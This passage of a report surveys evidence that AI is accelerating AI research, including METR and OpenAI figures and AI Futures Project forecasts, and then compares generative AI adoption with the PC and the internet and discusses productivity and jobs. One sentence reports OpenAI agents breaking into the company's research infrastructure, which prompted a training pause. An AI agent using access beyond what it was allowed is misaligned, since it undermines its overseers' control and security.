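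At the bottom of METR's range, where the overall pace rises only 1.3-fold, algorithmic progress would need to be 1.7 times as fast. The model produces that speedup after one year when s = 0.6. METR's low estimate is therefore consistent with what Cunningham and colleagues found, but its central estimate implies stronger feedback.

### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in March its agents completed, without help, 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%. Because the October rate on the longer tasks exceeded the March rate on the shorter ones, the length of task agents could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Part of the gain may come from researchers changing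 which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
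| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

By October, OpenAI's agents were working 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as many as in May. But time spent is a poor guide to who made the important contributions. When researchers named the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited all of them to people. Staff who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

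OpenAI also asked 101 research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If output is proportional to headcount, 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and the respondents use agents every day, so this is weak evidence, but the implied gain is far below the largest claims.

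At Anthropic, Claude writes 80% of the code, up from less than 5% before the company introduced Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Code output per person has risen eightfold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that under standard economic models this increase makes researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

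### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group later moved its forecasts well beyond 2027, then brought them forward again. It publishes forecast dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives two authors' median forecasts from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

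| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November they turned to a harder milestone, AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. They all now expected it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

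The spring revision shows how much the forecast depended on judgement. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. The second change alone shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Forecasters also disagree about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially as models improve, and this disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions", according to the August update.

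Partly for this reason, the August update added a simpler method. If AI makes programmers u times as fast today, and u − 1 doubles every d months, they become U times as fast after

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's central values were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. These give a date of May 2028 for an automated coder. The other rows change one value at a time.

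| Change | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

All the alternatives come from the same update. The present speed-up of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic staff, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR trial, as roughly a lower bound. Uncertainty about how useful AI is today therefore moves the date by more than two and a half years.

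The November revision came mainly from METR's study of Anthropic. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. When the authors kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for AI to replace the best researchers was February 2027. Extrapolating from the speed-ups staff reported gave mid-2028. The authors said they had published quickly and might have made errors, but thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

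METR's *Notes* list a simpler model, also by Kwa, that gives a much later date. In February 2026 it put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. That date is probably too late, because the model predates most of this year's evidence, but the gap shows how little the forecasts rest on a settled trend. The direction in which the forecasts moved in 2026 is more informative, since the evidence repeatedly showed faster progress than these forecasters expected.

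### Experiments and compute

A team of a million AI researchers would still have to wait for its experiments. If experiments take half of a project's time and can't go faster, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so this work is a large part of the process.

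The answer depends mainly on how far more or better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite answers from two versions of a standard economic model. Labour could easily replace compute in the first version, but the two had to grow together in the second, which accounted for the growing size of leading models.

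Better models also earn revenue that pays for more chips, so AI could relieve the shortage of compute as well as be slowed by it. This second kind of feedback is slower, because factories and power supplies take years to build. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

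### Self-reports and easy tests

Staff at Anthropic who used its best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. The figure could still be consistent with a doubled pace, because someone who becomes 12 times as fast at 55% of a job, and no faster at the rest, finishes the whole job about twice as fast.

Controlled trials would be better, but they have become difficult to run. METR (2026) found that many developers now refuse to take part because they might have to work without AI. Those who still take part probably gain less from AI, so the measured effect is too low. In another survey, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of people's work and 3 times in speed. METR's 1.9-fold figure is more convincing than the surveys because the benchmark index doesn't rely on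 people's estimates of their own productivity. No such independent measure supports the 80% attributed to AI.

The index has its own weakness, since research involves choosing problems as well as solving them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based mainly at Princeton gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious goals within a day, often because of poor data, and stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Still, the agents failed in judgement, and OpenAI's researchers also think their own judgement is better than their agents'.

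Cunningham and colleagues show that the feedback from AI speeding up AI research depends only on the skills used to improve algorithms. AI might therefore get better at those skills very quickly while its ability to do most other jobs improves at the old pace.

### One company, and a possible slowdown

Anthropic's record may not be typical, especially since some of its gains came from catching up with rivals. OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report on its agents. That is 17% above the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's public index, compared with the near-doubling at Anthropic. The two indexes cover different models and periods, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the whole industry has doubled its speed.

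Companies or governments could also decide to go slower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this on 12 September 2026, during METR's investigation. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had urged companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's proposal, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

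OpenAI's experience suggests that a partial slowdown can shift computing power to other models. In July it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents had broken into its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on its Astra models to more secure systems. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the computing power assigned to Astra in the training it tracked fell by 59% in the following week, but that increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

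## Is generative AI spreading faster than the PC and the internet did?

Even if AI companies speed up their own research, the results reach most of the economy only when other people use them. Economists can directly compare how fast AI is spreading with how fast earlier technologies spread, because the American government began asking workers about computers in 1984.

### Comparing users across forty years

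Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, took their main question from that government survey, which asked people whether they used a computer for their job. They replaced "a computer" with "Generative AI" and asked about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. They have repeated the survey every quarter since August 2024. The respondents come from a commercial online panel, so the economists weight the answers to match official figures on education, occupation and other characteristics. They also checked their results against a Pew survey that included people without internet access. In early 2024 Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, close to the 29% that the economists found later that year.

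The share of working-age adults using generative AI rose from 44.6% in August 2024 to 61.8% in May 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Growth was roughly linear, at about ten percentage points a year, as it would be near the middle of an S-curve. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* then shows a slight fall to 60.8% in August 2026. The share of workers using AI for their jobs fell more sharply, from 45% to 40.5%. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a drop that large in a survey of this size, but one quarter of data is not enough to establish a trend.

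To compare technologies at the same age, Bick and colleagues count from the first mass-market product:

| Technology | Starting date | Share of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| PC | IBM PC, August 1981 | 20% after 3 years, 70% after 22 |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, April 1995 | 20% after 2 years, 60% after 7 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 45% after 2 years, 61% after almost 4 |

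The 45% comes from the version of the paper published in 2026, which finds that AI spread faster at work than the PC had. The working paper put the figure at 39% and found that AI was spreading at work about as fast as the PC had.

### The choice of starting date

The starting dates are debatable, and Bick and colleagues chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. The PC's date could be earlier, since three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Generative AI's could be too, since OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-3 in 2020.

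According to the tracker, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that PCs took, which implies roughly 11 years for the PC. AI took about half as long as the PC if it is counted from 2020, and less than a quarter as long if it is counted from 2022 and the PC from 1977. AI spread faster in each case, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the start dates.

AI was also much easier to start using. Early PCs were expensive, and getting online required a computer, a modem and a subscription. Chatbots are often free and run on devices people already own. By 2022, 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) attributes AI's rapid spread partly to existing digital infrastructure and to people's ability to use the technology without training.

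This advantage matters most outside work. In the working paper, 27% of workers used AI at work in 2024, close to the 25% who used computers at work in 1984. But 34% of adults used AI outside work, compared with 5% who had used a computer at home. These last two measures differ slightly, because AI use counts anywhere outside work, not just at home. People will try a free product even if it is only slightly useful, so AI's faster spread doesn't show that it is more valuable than the PC was.

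Students faced particularly few obstacles to using generative AI. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80% of students at one elite American college adopted it in under two years. Computers took more than 20 years to reach that share of working-age Americans, and the internet took about 15.

ChatGPT's growth has slowed. It gained its first million users in five days and had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to AI Frontier, a website that collects adoption figures. Weekly users numbered 300 million in December 2024 and doubled about every seven months until late 2025. At the rate since then, doubling would take about two years. The service also gained fewer users per month after late 2025, so its growth was no longer exponential.

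### Occasional use, regular use and hours of work

Adoption rates count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month the same as a programmer who uses an AI agent all day. The table combines the August 2026 figures from Bick and colleagues' tracker with those in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Measure, United States | Share |
|---|---|
| Working-age adults who use generative AI | 60.8% |
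| Workers who use it for their jobs | 40.5% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week | 32% |
| Employees who use AI at work every day | 16% |
| Work hours that involve generative AI | 5.3% |
| Work hours that generative AI saves | 2.1% |

Dividing the hours by the share of workers who use AI suggests that a user spends about 13% of their working time on it, or five hours in a 40-hour week, and saves about two hours. Both figures rely on workers' own estimates. Computer records suggest lighter use. Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) reports that the monitoring company ActivTrak examined 443 million working hours and found that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their time in AI tools. ActivTrak's data cover only its customers, so they don't contradict the national survey.

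Regular use is growing faster than occasional use. In Gallup's surveys, the share of employees using AI at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 to nearly half in late 2025 and 53% in the third quarter of 2026. Between late 2025 and that quarter, daily use rose by a third, from 12% (reported in The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*) to 16%.

But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that among people who use AI for work, the average time spent using it each week was flat between late 2024 and May 2026. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but the highest adoption rate for any single task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Even people doing the same task often differ in whether they use AI for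 it.

Hours of use may become a worse measure as agents improve. An employee who spends five minutes giving instructions to an agent that works for three hours would probably report five minutes. The researchers also found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, which suggests that use could grow without many new users.

Daily use at work is uncommon in most other countries too. An OECD survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries found that 60% to 75% of adults in most of the larger or richer economies used generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% used it daily for work (Nairametrics, *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge*, 2026).

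International comparisons of adoption can vary widely with the measure. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) reports Stanford's estimates that generative AI had reached 53% of the world's population but only 28.3% of Americans. The United States ranked 24th, which puts most countries below 28.3%, so the two figures are almost certainly based on different measures.

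### Why surveys of firms disagree

At the end of 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). About 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. TechInformed, citing the same research, reports that 78% of the labour force worked for firms that had adopted AI.

All three could be true. Suppose an economy has 10 firms with 500 workers each and 90 firms with 10 workers each. If nine firms of each size adopt AI, only 18% of firms have adopted it, but they employ 78% of workers. If slightly more than half of those workers use it, then 41% of all workers use it. Employees may also use chatbots without telling their managers, and managers may not count minor uses.

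Adoption figures also depend on how survey questions are worded. The Census Bureau previously asked whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* weighted the answers by employment and found that adoption had slipped to 11% by late 2025. The bureau broadened its question that November, so later figures aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that a quarter of firms were using AI.

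The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for AI by September 2026. But its data appear to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card and payment software company, and these customers may adopt new software earlier than most firms.

### Electrification and the productivity paradox

Generative AI reached most countries unusually quickly. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, and ChatGPT was available in most of the world within months. But early arrival doesn't guarantee a large economic effect. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted new technologies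 but had fallen further behind in how intensively they used them.

Factory electrification shows why the effect can take decades. In steam-powered factories, a large central engine turned long shafts, which drove the machines through belts. As the economist Paul David recounted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), many owners first used electricity to drive the existing shafts. This saved some energy but left the factory much as it was.

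The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, stresses that this required manufacturers to redesign their factories. Many manufacturers had little reason to abandon buildings that still worked. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1899 and only about half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s.

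A technology can be widely adopted long before it delivers most of its benefits. Suppose that replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor raises output by 2%, that redesigning the whole factory raises it by 30%, and that owners rebuild one-thirtieth of their factories each year. If every owner buys a motor immediately, adoption reaches 100% in the first year. But after ten years only a third of factories have the new design, and total output is up by about 11%, compared with 30% once every factory is rebuilt.

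Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", which is now known as the Solow paradox. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade. Even during this boom, some economists expected little from the internet. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 the internet's economic impact would be no greater than the fax machine's. Krugman argued that Metcalfe's law was flawed because most people have nothing to say to each other.

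The productivity J-curve, proposed by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how a useful technology can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a week, and their company moves ten of them to redesigning its processes around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and productivity appears to fall by 10% because the statistics don't count the new processes as output. If 100 workers later make 120 units a week, productivity appears to rise by a third, but this overstates the improvement because part of the gain is a return on the earlier work.

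Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the "harvest phase" had begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) disagreed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judged that AI's effect on productivity was still small and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predated generative AI. Weak productivity growth would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that firms are still reorganising or that AI is less useful than they hoped.

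### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalised from this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that people can remain in control of AI and that its largest economic effects will take decades. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

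Their forecast separates four processes with different speeds:

- Invention produces new methods, such as language models.
- Innovation turns those methods into products. A model that can draft a legal document still has to become reliable enough for a law firm to use.
- Adoption is the decision by a person or organisation to use a product.
- Adaptation changes jobs, companies, laws and habits so that people can use it well.

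A breakthrough in the first process doesn't automatically speed up the others. A hospital may still need to test a diagnostic system, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes, however quickly the underlying model improved.

Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the popular reading of Bick and colleagues' comparison with the PC because it ignored how many hours people used each technology and how much more a PC cost. They argued that AI might have spread more slowly by a different measure. The 2026 data support their point about hours, since AI still accounts for only about one in twenty work hours. But there are no comparable records for early PC users, so nobody can say which technology was ahead in hours of use.

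The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already using chatbots in medicine, law and other cautious professions without waiting for their institutions to adapt. It also argued that an AI company could automate its own research even if AI had not spread more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable for AI's spread through the economy could then be right for years while capabilities advanced much faster than they expected.

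Another objection is that AI may do some of the adapting itself. An AI agent can connect old software to new, rewrite a procedure or teach an employee to use it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Agents can also operate programs designed for people, so a firm may not need to replace its systems first. If AI halved the cost of reorganising, more firms would find it worthwhile, and each could finish sooner.

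This objection is strongest for work that is already digital. AI companies have reorganised much of their programming around agents within about a year. The objection is weaker where trust, physical equipment or the law slows adoption. AI can draft a hospital's new safety procedure, but the hospital still has to approve it. In Bick and colleagues' surveys, about 79% of software developers used AI for work, compared with 10% of licensed practical nurses.

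In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with critics from the AI Futures Project that AI would remain a normal technology until someone developed a much stronger form of general AI. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. They still disagree, mainly about whether and when that will happen.

### Output, profits and jobs in 2026

AI has affected the American economy more through what companies spend on building it than through the work it does. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. He found that construction and equipment had raised GDP by about 0.3%. When he also counted the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rose, he found that the boom had raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about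 0.3 percentage points.

The effect is small for such a large investment because most of the equipment comes from abroad. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* gives Furman's estimate that imports account for about 75% of data-centre investment. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and imports $75 million of equipment, the project directly adds only $25 million to American GDP. Estimates that count the investment without subtracting imports are much higher. The boom also pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing.

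Furman warned that his result came from a single model. It also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which he considers "debatable and not large".

Other estimates of productivity gains depend on whom researchers ask. In a working paper, Bick and colleagues converted workers' reported time savings of 1.4% into a potential productivity gain of 1.1%. At the same ratio, the 2.1% saving in August 2026 would imply a gain of about 1.6%. The actual gain would be lower if workers used some of the saved time for breaks or less valuable tasks. Executives report much smaller gains. In *High hopes*, Klement describes a survey of more than 6,000 executives in four countries, who estimated an average gain of about 0.3% over three years and expected another 1.4% over the following three.

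In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The question doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the share could stay the same even if the companies that benefit were gaining more each year. Profits also don't capture all of AI's benefits. If competing firms all use AI to cut costs and then lower their prices, their customers gain but profits may not rise.

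The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from slower hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause.

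AI is unlikely to have caused the whole gap, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had changed how they worked. Interest rates had risen sharply over the previous year, and many technology companies were shrinking after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The estimate also assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have continued on its old trend. AI may have contributed more to the later part of the decline, but a total for the whole economy doesn't show how much was due to AI rather than these other causes.

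Employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by almost 20%, according to Stanford research reported by Exame. But national employment data don't yet show large-scale losses, and Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on the labour market were small and somewhat mixed.

According to IBTimes UK, Furman fears that companies might lay off workers in a recession and use AI instead of rehiring them. Employment could then fall suddenly even if AI use had been spreading gradually.
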